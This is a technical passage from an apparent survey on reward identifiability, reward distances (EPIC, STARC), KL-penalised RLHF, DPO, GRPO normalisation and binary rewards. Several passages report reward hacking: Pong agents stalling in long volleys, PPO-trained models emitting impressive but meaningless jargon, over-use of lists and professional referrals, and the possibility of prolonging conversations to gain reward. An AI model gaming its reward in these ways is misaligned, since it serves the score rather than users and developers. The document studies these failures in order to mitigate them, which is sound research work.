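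This affects every source of data that depends on the reward only through the action values Q. The main example is demonstrations by an expert, whether the expert is perfect or makes mistakes more often when they lose less reward. Even complete knowledge of how the expert acts cannot determine how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results.

Comparisons of episodes that people see are better in this respect, provided that people judge the summed reward. Each comparison concerns particular results, so the comparisons would reveal a redistribution of reward between possible results. They still leave potential shaping undetermined, but this is harmless in the new environment too if that environment has the same final states and discount factor. But if a new move becomes possible, the old comparisons provide no information about it.

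The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action, because then there is nothing to redistribute. A designer can build this restriction into the reward model, but the restriction may be wrong. For example, a delivery robot's reward for crossing a road should presumably depend on whether it gets across.

Pong is a practical example of poor coverage in which the game itself did not change. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the comparisons did not cover the behaviour that the agents learned later. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys.

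### Measuring the distance between rewards

Training often stops before it reaches an optimal policy, so two rewards with the same optimal policies can still produce very different results. Suppose the original reward assigns 0, 1 and 2 to outcomes A, B and C, and a modified reward assigns them 1.9, −50 and 2. C is the best outcome under both. A learner that has not yet discovered C would settle for B under the original reward, but under the modified reward it would settle for A, the worst outcome under the original.

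A change to the reward avoids this kind of reversal if it preserves the ranking of all policies. S′-redistribution does so because it leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. Potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number also preserve the ranking. A useful measure of the distance between two rewards should be unaffected by these three changes but sensitive to others.

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), ignores potential shaping, scale and constant shifts. It first converts each reward into a standard form:

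C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, b, v) − R(s, b, v) − γR(u, b, v)],

where u and v are random states and b is a random action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions, the same one for both states. If someone adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, the first term in the brackets contributes −γΦ(s′) and the second contributes Φ(s). These cancel the addition, and the remaining averages of Φ cancel one another.

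EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance. This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the distance. In experiments, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in environments that were not used to train the reward model.

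EPIC can ignore a constant added to the reward at every step because, in a discounted task that never ends, adding it is a form of potential shaping. This does not hold in a task that the agent can end, such as the small world.

Because EPIC draws v at random, it also evaluates rewards for moves that never happen, such as a move from A straight to G in the small world. A reward model's training data contains no such moves, so its scores for them may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for this and uses information about the environment's transitions to stay closer to the data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related case where the sample contains only a few of the possible moves.

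A more basic problem is that EPIC does not remove the effect of S′-redistribution. Suppose every action leads to one of two final states with equal probability, and two rewards both include +100 for the first state and −100 for the second. These terms average zero for every action, so they do not affect which action is best. One reward also gives 1 for going left, and the other gives 1 for going right. The two rewards have opposite optimal policies, but the EPIC distance between them is close to zero because the shared terms make them almost perfectly correlated.

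EPIC has a proven limit on how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. But this limit grows with the size of the rewards, and rewards of ±100 make it too loose to be useful when only 1 unit of return is at stake. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC avoids this problem. Its own family of distances removes S′-redistribution as well as potential shaping and scale. Skalse and colleagues showed that only potential shaping and S′-redistribution leave the advantage under a fixed policy unchanged, so this advantage can serve as the standard form. Computing it requires knowledge of the environment's transitions, which EPIC does not need.

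### Do people compare sums of reward?

All the results for comparisons so far assume that people judge a clip by the reward collected in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) questioned this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In another, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because only the scrape is penalised, but most people would probably prefer the second.

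They propose that people judge regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of optimal behaviour. When moves have certain results and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)).

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The rewards for two steps towards the goal sum to −2, as do the rewards for two steps away from it. But the steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4, two for the wasted steps and two for the extra distance.

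When outcomes are uncertain, the regret of an action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the negative of its advantage under an optimal policy. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly proposed that feedback follows the advantage, but under the learner's current policy instead of an optimal one.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They also show that comparisons based on summed reward may fail to do this when people make no mistakes, when episodes can differ in length, or when each clip contains only one move. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward for every possible move, but they make different assumptions. Knox and colleagues compare only clips of equal length, which leaves a constant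 added to every reward undetermined. Their single-move case concerns the discount factor, which Skalse and colleagues take as known.

Knox and colleagues also collected comparisons from people in a grid world. The regret model predicted these choices better and led to policies that matched the task's intended reward more closely. However, this evidence comes from one simple type of task, tested by the researchers who proposed the model. People can only judge regret if they recognise good decisions, which is harder in a task they do not know well. Knox and colleagues suspect that instructions can also affect whether people judge the decision or its outcome.

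If people judge by regret, their comparisons depend on the reward only through the optimal advantages. By the argument of Skalse and colleagues, rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution then produce the same comparisons, so comparisons lose the benefit they would otherwise have when the environment changes.

### When an advantage can serve as a reward

Most systems fit a reward on the assumption that people compare the summed rewards of clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked what these systems learn if people compare regrets instead. Both models of preference put a sum over the steps of each clip into the same logistic function. If people sum optimal advantages, the fitted "reward" is therefore an estimate of the optimal advantage.

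This is the original reward shaped with the ideal potential Φ = V*, averaged over the possible next states. In the small world, the fitted values would again be 0 for A→B and B→G and −0.19 for B→A, so an agent could choose the action with the highest value in each state. It would also find the right policy if it treated the values as rewards and maximised their sum. No reward is above 0, and every state has an action that earns 0, so the best return from every state is 0. The best actions are therefore exactly those with a reward of 0, whatever the discount factor.

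The argument requires the highest value in every state to be exactly 0. Comparing clips of equal length cannot ensure this, because it leaves a constant undetermined. Suppose we add c to all three values in the small world. With γ = 0.9, finishing from B is worth c and looping forever is worth 10c − 1, so looping is better once c exceeds about 0.11. At c = 0.2, looping is worth 1 and finishing is worth only 0.2. An agent that just chooses the action with the highest value in each state is unaffected by c.

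A negative constant instead makes each further move lower the return, so the agent may end the episode as soon as it can, even by failing. Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They predicted that agents would avoid ending the episode if some loop had a positive total reward, and would seek to end it if all loops had negative totals. In 75 of 1,080 runs, treating the values as rewards gave a different result from choosing the highest value directly. They correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those runs.

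One remedy is to let clips continue after the episode ends, with a reward of 0 for every further step. People can then compare stopping with continuing, which gives information about the constant. In 30 grid worlds, this brought the highest value in each state significantly closer to 0, though it did not reach 0.

A designer could also subtract the highest value in each state from all values in that state. This worked perfectly in the 90 grid worlds, where the simulated preferences followed regret. Knox and colleagues advise against it because the subtraction can change the optimal policy if people judge by summed reward instead.

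When the fitted values were accurate enough, they also sped up learning. Across 100 grid worlds, Q-learning was faster with values learned from 100,000 simulated comparisons than with the true reward. This may help explain why the rewards that Christiano and colleagues learned sometimes worked better than the true ones. However, the simulated preferences were designed to follow regret, so they are not evidence of how people form preferences.

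Knox and colleagues extend their interpretation to language models. Developers of chat models typically fit a score to comparisons of single replies, then train the model to maximise the score of each reply separately. The same training is correct if the score is an optimal advantage, which already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, but it ignores that effect if the score is a reward. Knox and colleagues experimented only with grid worlds, so their results do not show which interpretation fits how people compare chatbot replies.

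For a question with a single answer, the two models make the same predictions. The two answers being compared start from the same prompt and end the episode, so the summed reward and the regret differ only by a constant and a sign. The difference between the models matters for longer conversations, particularly if someone adds up the scores of several replies. People compare replies to the same prompt, so their comparisons don't determine the constant added to every score for that prompt. If these constants are mostly positive, a language model trained on the sum could increase its return by prolonging the conversation.

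## From 2019: the KL penalty narrows the set of harmless transformations

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four responses to a text, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The language model then maximised the predicted reward minus the KL penalty.

If there is no KL penalty, a developer can change the scores of the answers to a prompt in almost any way and leave the best policy unchanged, as long as the best answer still scores highest. The penalty makes the best policy depend on the differences between the scores as well.

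### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the training maximises

Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Each answer's probability is thus its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward and divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1.

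To see why this policy is best, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

If this expression replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel and the objective becomes

β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π = π*.

In the example with three answers, the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the three products are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, or about 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives the best policy, (0.28, 0.38, 0.34), which still gives the worst answer 28% of the time. This policy's objective is log 2.15 ≈ 0.77, compared with 0.5 for the unchanged model and −0.30 for always giving the third answer.

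*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the formula assumes the policy can be an arbitrary function. A real network may not be able to reach π*. The expression β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*) still ranks the policies that the network can reach, and the best of these has the smallest divergence from π*.

The same expression makes two senses of policy invariance equivalent. If two rewards have the same π* for every prompt, their penalised objectives differ only by a constant, so they also rank all policies in the same order. Without the penalty, having the same optimal policies is a much weaker condition, because the rewards can still rank other policies differently.

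### Shifts, scales and other increasing changes

Adding a constant c to the rewards of all answers to a prompt multiplies every product by exp(c/β), and the division by Z removes this factor. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. For a fixed β and reference model, no other change preserves the best policy, because the formula for r(y) shows that π* determines the reward up to the term β log Z. (Answers that the reference model never gives are an exception, since their probability stays at zero whatever their reward.)

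Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Other increasing transformations, which keep the order of the answers but change the relative distances between their rewards, generally give a policy that no choice of β would have produced. (If a prompt's answers have only two different rewards, every increasing transformation amounts to a shift and a change of scale.)

The table shows the best policy for four versions of the rewards. The last column is for best-of-n sampling instead, with n = 2. The reference model writes two answers, and the program returns the one with the higher reward.

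| Rewards | No penalty | Penalty with β = 1 | Best of two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | always the third | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.36, 0.45, 0.19 |
| 5, 6, 7 | always the third | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.36, 0.45, 0.19 |
| 0, 2, 4 | always the third | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 | 0.36, 0.45, 0.19 |
| 0, 1, 5 | always the third | 0.04, 0.05, 0.91 | 0.36, 0.45, 0.19 |

Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of the answers. With two samples, it returns the first answer only if both samples are that answer, which happens with probability 0.6² = 0.36 under any rewards that rank it last. Like the KL penalty, best-of-n keeps the policy close to the reference model, but no strictly increasing transformation of the reward changes the resulting policy.

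Rescaling the reward can also be harmless under the penalty if the program adjusts β itself. The 2019 experiments either kept β constant or varied it during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value. When β varies this way, doubling the rewards leads the program to double β as well, so the best policy stays the same.

Scaling rewards by a factor that differs from prompt to prompt is not harmless. Multiplying the rewards for one prompt by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10 for that prompt, so the model moves further from the reference there than on other prompts.

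### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt cannot be detected by comparing those answers, and it does not change the best policy under the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used these two facts in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train without a separate reward model.

Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for r(y) above. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term β log Z cancels. This is fortunate, because computing Z would require a sum over all possible answers. What remains is

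P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))).

DPO replaces π* with the language model's probabilities and adjusts them to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The log-ratio β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) serves as the reward. In the example with three answers and β = 1, the log-ratios of the best policy are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original rewards minus log Z.

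Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards produce the same comparisons and the same best policy under the penalty. They also prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains a log-ratio, so restricting the reward to log-ratios excludes no policy that the ordinary method could find. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the same classes apply when the objective rewards randomness (entropy) instead of closeness to a reference model.

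The two methods are exactly equivalent only if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the penalty makes this assumption matter more. For the people in the previous section who always choose the better answer 80% of the time, the fitted scores are about 0.97 apart even if the true rewards are (0, 1, 10). Without a penalty, this error is harmless in a one-step problem because the third answer has both the highest true reward and the highest fitted score. With β = 1, the best policy for the true rewards gives the third answer 99.9% of the time, but the best policy for the fitted scores gives it only 33% of the time.

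In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO (proximal policy optimisation) at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. These results show that DPO works in practice, but not that the two methods always learn the same policy, since with limited data they can generalise differently from the same comparisons.

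### The log-ratio of a token as a shaped reward

DPO treats the whole answer as one action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues showed what the same log-ratios mean when each token is an action. Let V*(s) be the highest expected reward, minus the penalty, that the model can still collect after writing the text s. For a token a that extends s to s′, they derive

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s).

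The right-hand side is the token's reward plus potential-based shaping with potential V* and γ = 1. A finished answer has V* = 0 because no further reward can follow.

Suppose the first of the three answers is a single token, while the second and third share their first token and differ in the second. The model gets its reward only at the end. With β = 1, V* is 0.77 at the start and 1.36 after the shared token, so the log-ratios are as follows.

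| Answer | First token | Second token | Sum | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.77 | none | −0.77 | 0 |
| Second | 0.59 | −0.36 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Third | 0.59 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 2 |

The sparse reward is now dense. The shared token earns a positive reward because the better answers are still possible after it, and the second token determines which of those two answers the model gives. Each answer's token rewards add up to 0.77 less than its original reward, so the comparisons between answers are unchanged.

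This is the ideal potential that Ng and colleagues recommended in 1999, adapted to the KL penalty. A language model's next-token probabilities must sum to 1 after every text, so the log-ratios don't have the free constant that caused problems for fitted advantages in the previous section.

Potential-based shaping remains harmless under the penalty. With γ = 1 and a potential of 0 for finished answers, it adds the same amount, −Φ(x), to the total reward of every answer to the prompt x. The penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities, so shaping doesn't change it. The same cancellation works in other environments, and Skalse and colleagues proved that only potential shaping and S′-redistribution preserve an entropy-regularised policy. In the small world with states A, B and G, the bonus of 0.2 for moving from A to B left the optimal policy unchanged, but it would change the policy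 of an agent with an entropy term.

The experiments in *From r to Q* used a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, the researchers put a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a correct summary, and both errors stood out in the token log-ratios. How well the log-ratios locate errors beyond this example remains open.

Because the potentials cancel along a text, the continuation with the highest probability under π* is also the one with the highest reward, counting the penalty towards the reference model and the value of the last state. A second experiment tested this with a search that kept the five most probable partial summaries. The search raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over ordinary generation, with GPT-4 as the judge. Wider searches produced much longer summaries and lower win rates, so the reward implied by a DPO model can apparently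 have exploitable errors too.

### Transformations meant to change the best policy

If the reward model is wrong about the answers it scores highest, a developer may not want to preserve the policy that is best under that model. Several recent methods therefore pass the scores through a function that levels off at the high end. Researchers often call this "reward shaping", but it replaces the reward instead of adding a potential-based term to it, so the 1999 theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

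Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived their curve from the goal of training. They assumed that each answer is either good or not, and that the trained policy should sample from the reference model's answers given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, this policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·P(good | y). With β = 1, the best policy under the KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)), so the reward has to be log P(good | y). With the same reward and another β, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·P(good | y)^(1/β).

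They count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer with the score r_ref. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of this as σ(r − r_ref), and the new reward is

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

Far below r_ref, the curve is almost a straight line, so improving a bad answer raises the reward about as much as it did before the transformation. Above r_ref, the curve levels off towards 0. Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference answer with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. At β = 1, the raw scores multiply the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, while the transformed scores multiply it by 1.01. A reward model can hardly tell such answers apart reliably, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify its errors.

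Subtracting r_ref is essential because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. In the example with three answers, applying log σ without subtracting r_ref gives the best policy (0.49, 0.36, 0.15). Adding 5 to every score first, which would be harmless without log σ, changes the best policy to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), and training then has almost no effect.

Wang and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 models with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, r_ref was an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's answers fall below. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". They measured success with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons and with a prompted PaLM 2 model.

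The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting model, according to both judges. Comparing at equal distances matters because flattening the scores also reduces their range, which alone would act like a larger β. The models also wrote fewer answers as lists and told people to consult a professional less often, two tricks that the reward models overvalued. In a separate test, centring alone changed nothing, as the theory predicts for subtracting a constant per prompt, and the log-sigmoid without centring gave worse results than the raw reward.

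The transformation also changes how two rewards combine. Suppose one answer beats its reference answer with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores of the two answers have the same sum. The transformed scores sum to the logarithm of the probability that an answer beats its reference on both measures, if the two judgements are independent. That probability is 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second, a ratio of about 1.8. This explains why the transformation also improved best-of-n sampling in the tests with two rewards. It could not have improved best-of-n sampling with a single reward, because it keeps the ranking of the answers to each prompt.

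### A bounded reward, and the part played by its scale

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

u = σ(r − r_ref),

averaged over several reference answers from the starting model. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the new answer to one of the old ones. It always lies between 0 and 1, and it is steepest at r = r_ref, where training starts. Unlike the log-sigmoid, it is also flat for very bad answers, so it gives little incentive to turn a terrible answer into a merely bad one.

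They argue that a reward should be bounded, because very large rewards make the critic's estimates unstable. They also argue that it should rise quickly at first and then level off, because high scores are the least reliable. In their data, the reward model's preference score followed an outside judge's win rate up to about 0.8 and became less informative above that.

In their main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. The table gives the win rate, corrected for answer length, against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers.

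| Reward given to PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Score minus the running mean, divided by the standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score from a reward model with averaged weights (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Centred sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% |

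Training on the raw score kept raising the reward while the answers became useless. One model was asked for slides about chip design in aerospace and produced a string of impressive but meaningless technical words.

The second-best method in the table, rescaling by the minimum and maximum, only shifts and scales the reward, apart from the drift of the two running values. For the penalised optimum, it therefore amounts to choosing another β. All methods used the same small penalty weight, 0.005, so most of the improvement from 0.1% to 70.8% may come from a stronger effective penalty, which a developer could also get by raising β. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the scale, but it leaves the rewards larger than dividing by their whole range does, which is consistent with its failure.

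The shape of the curve seems to matter more when training runs longer. In a second pass through the data, win rates fell with min-max rescaling and with WARM but stayed high with PAR.

The log-sigmoid's poor result does not refute Wang and colleagues, because for helpfulness they used it only with penalty weights of about 0.02 or more, at least four times the weight in this comparison.

Even with a bounded reward, the best policy can be far from the reference model. At a KL weight of 0.005, PAR's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving an answer with a preference probability of 0.99 rather than one with 0.9 by exp(0.09/0.005), or about 66 million. PAR's benefits therefore probably come from how training proceeds, as Fu and colleagues suggest when they point to the critic.

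Further tests support this. With Gemma2-9B on another data set, PPO collapsed to a win rate of zero when it used the raw score but remained stable with PAR. The differences were smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama 3.1 8B, PAR ended at about 0.62, against 0.52 for the raw score. With Qwen3-4B, PAR ended slightly behind the raw score, at 0.81 against 0.84. DPO, which uses no explicit reward, reached about 0.74 with the Llama model. Fu and colleagues also report that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that it gives developers more time to stop training before the answers get worse.

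### A learned shaping function that claims invariance

Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does claim the protection of the 1999 theorem. The method, MeRLa, trains a small network on 64 auxiliary tasks before the main training. The network's output Φ(x, y), multiplied by 0.3, then becomes part of the reward for the whole answer. To preserve the best policy, Chu requires that Φ be a sum over tokens,

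Φ(x, y) = Σ [γφ(text after the token) − φ(text before the token)],

where φ is a potential over unfinished and finished texts.

With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave φ(finished answer) − φ(prompt). Contrary to Chu's proof sketch, this remainder depends on the policy, because the policy chooses the finished answer and nothing in the method sets that answer's potential to zero. In the example with three answers, let φ be 10 for the first finished answer and 0 for all other texts. The rewards change from 0, 1, 2 to 3, 1, 2, and the worst answer becomes the best, with or without the KL penalty.

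With γ below 1, the intermediate potentials do not even cancel, because the formula adds up the terms without discounting them.

Chu also trains the network to stay close to this form, and reports a small remaining error of 0.0034 as evidence that the policy is safe. Chu concedes that the guarantee is exact only when the error is zero. But even an error of zero would not show that the policy is safe, because any function Φ(x, y) fits the form exactly if φ equals Φ/γ for finished answers and 0 for all other texts.

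The proof for γ = 1 would hold if the potential of finished answers were set to zero. The shaping term would then be −φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer to a prompt. Chu's main experiments used GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and would cancel this term, so the term would not affect training.

Chu nevertheless reports large gains with Llama 3 8B. Averaged over three runs, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 84.3% with plain GRPO to 90.8% with MeRLa, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 44.5% to 53.4%. If these gains are real, they cannot come from shaping that leaves the policy unchanged. They more likely come from the network's training objective, which rewards it for giving preferred answers a higher total reward than rejected ones. This makes the network a second reward model, so whether it improves the best policy depends on how well it scores answers.

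## From 2024: binary and graded rewards for whole answers

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

Checkers also make mistakes, mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers and a reward model on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check. The best rule-based checker accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, while the strictest accepted only 10% of the correct answers. A reward model with a low pass mark accepted 92% of the correct answers but 46% of the wrong ones.

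### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024, and DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. For each prompt x, the model writes a group of M answers, often 8 or 16. If answer yᵢ gets the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Most programs add a tiny constant to the denominator so that they never divide by zero. Leaving aside some refinements, training then moves the model's parameters in the direction

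(1/M) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x).

All tokens of an answer share its advantage, and the group's mean does the job of PPO's critic.

The division cancels any positive factor applied to a prompt's rewards, as in the earlier example with a factor of 10, and subtracting the mean cancels any added constant. The updates stay the same, even if the factor and the constant differ from prompt to prompt. For a binary reward, any two numbers can therefore replace 0 and 1 as long as the correct answer gets the higher one.

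Changing the sizes of graded rewards can change their effect on training, even if their order stays the same. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 give −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, so training now makes the middle answer less likely.

In the previous section's penalised objective, doubling all rewards had the same effect as halving β. GRPO usually has the KL penalty as a separate term, so doubling the rewards has no effect, because the division removes the factor of 2 before the penalty is added.

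The same division can magnify trivial differences. The rewards (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51) and (0, 0, 0, 1) both give three advantages of −0.58 and one of 1.73. If the extra 0.01 is noise from a reward model, training reinforces the answer that received it as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct answer in a group of four.

### Groups without a signal

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With a binary reward and a success rate of p, the probability of this is

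p^M + (1 − p)^M.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the example of a 10% success rate and 8 samples, where 43% of groups have no signal. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups have none, and the model has to write about 100 answers to get one informative group. Even in groups of 64, every answer would fail 53% of the time. Prompts that the model solves 99% of the time are just as uninformative, but the model also has little left to learn from them.

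A variant called DAPO replaces groups without a signal by sampling more prompts. This keeps the training batches full, but prompts that the model never solves still contribute nothing to training. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The scale of the rewards matters again, so a difference of 0.01 has a hundredth of the effect of a difference of 1.

### What training on binary rewards maximises

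Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that choices such as subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation affect what the training maximises, although they look like technical measures to make updates less noisy.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, and let ∇p be the direction in which p rises fastest. Suppose that s of the other answers in a group are correct. An algorithm then gives the next answer some weight b_s if it is correct and a_s if it is wrong. Giving every answer the weight a_s would change nothing on average, just like adding a constant to all rewards. Only the extra weight for correct answers has an effect, so the average update is (b_s − a_s)∇p. Averaging over s gives

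average update = h′(p)·∇p,

which is the gradient of some function h(p). The algorithm therefore climbs h(p), averaged over the prompts.

For a plain policy gradient, which gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, h(p) is p. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on the correct answers in each group and skips groups that have none, and its h(p) is close to log p. For GRPO, h(p) is close to 2 arcsin √p, because dividing ∇p by the standard deviation of a binary reward, √(p(1 − p)), gives exactly the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

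The logarithm and the arcsine are limits for large groups. The table shows the slope h′(p), the weight each method gives to ∇p. The values for 8 samples come from Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups.

| Method | p = 1% | p = 50% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, large groups | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Rejection sampling, 8 samples | 7.7 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
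| GRPO, large groups | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| GRPO, 8 samples | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

With 8 samples, hard prompts get much less extra weight than the limits suggest, because most of their groups contain no correct answer. ∇p is also usually small when p is close to 0 or 1. Prompts that the model solves about half the time therefore tend to change it most, even under GRPO.

If the model can represent any policy, these differences don't affect the optimum, because the model can reach p = 1 for every prompt, which maximises every increasing function h. For a single prompt, all these functions rank policies in the same order.

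A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change that helps with one prompt may hurt another. Suppose a limited model can reach only three combinations of success rates on two prompts:

| Success rates | Average of p | Average of log p | Average of 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0.70 | −0.357 | 1.98 |
| 92% and 52% | 0.72 | −0.369 | 2.09 |
| 100% and 42% | 0.71 | −0.434 | 2.28 |

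The plain average is highest for success rates of 92% and 52%. The logarithm heavily penalises a low success rate on any prompt, so it ranks 70% and 70% first. The arcsine is steep near p = 1, so it ranks 100% and 42% first. The normalisation therefore preserves the best policy of an unlimited model but not the ranking of the policies that a limited model can reach.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. By their formula, h(p) for Dr. GRPO is just p times a constant. Their analysis leaves out the KL penalty, the limit on the size of updates, and the division by answer length in the usual form of GRPO. With a KL penalty, the choice of h matters even for a single prompt, because the objective is then h(p) minus the penalty instead of p minus the penalty.

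### A binary reward does not choose among correct answers

In the example with three answers, the reference model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose a check scores the first answer 0 and the other two 1. A policy then earns the maximum expected reward of 1 if it always gives the second answer, always gives the third, or mixes the two in any proportion. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a binary reward has infinitely many optimal policies whenever more than one answer is correct.

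A KL penalty breaks the tie. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1, so the second answer remains three times as likely as the third. The policy still gives the wrong answer 36% of the time at β = 1, but less than 0.01% of the time at β = 0.1. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches (0, 0.75, 0.25), which is the reference model restricted to correct answers. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and shows that, of all policies that are always correct, it has the smallest divergence from the reference model.

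If a developer drops the penalty by setting β = 0, the tie returns, and chance details of training determine the mixture of correct answers.

Dymetman argues that a small penalty may not preserve variety either if the model cannot represent the filtered model. One of his examples has five possible answers, of which the first three are correct. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Compare two policies:

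- One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the reference model's proportions among the correct answers. Its divergence from the reference model is about 0.44.
- The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of cases. Its divergence is about 1.22.

The concentrated policy's penalised objective is higher by 0.05 − 0.78β. The concentrated policy therefore scores higher when β is below about 0.064, although it is much further from the filtered model. If a limited model cannot have both variety and a slightly higher success rate, a small β favours the success rate. Dymetman illustrates the resulting collapse with a toy experiment.

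This could explain why several studies cited by Dymetman found that RLVR training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for large k, sometimes below the level of the original model. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

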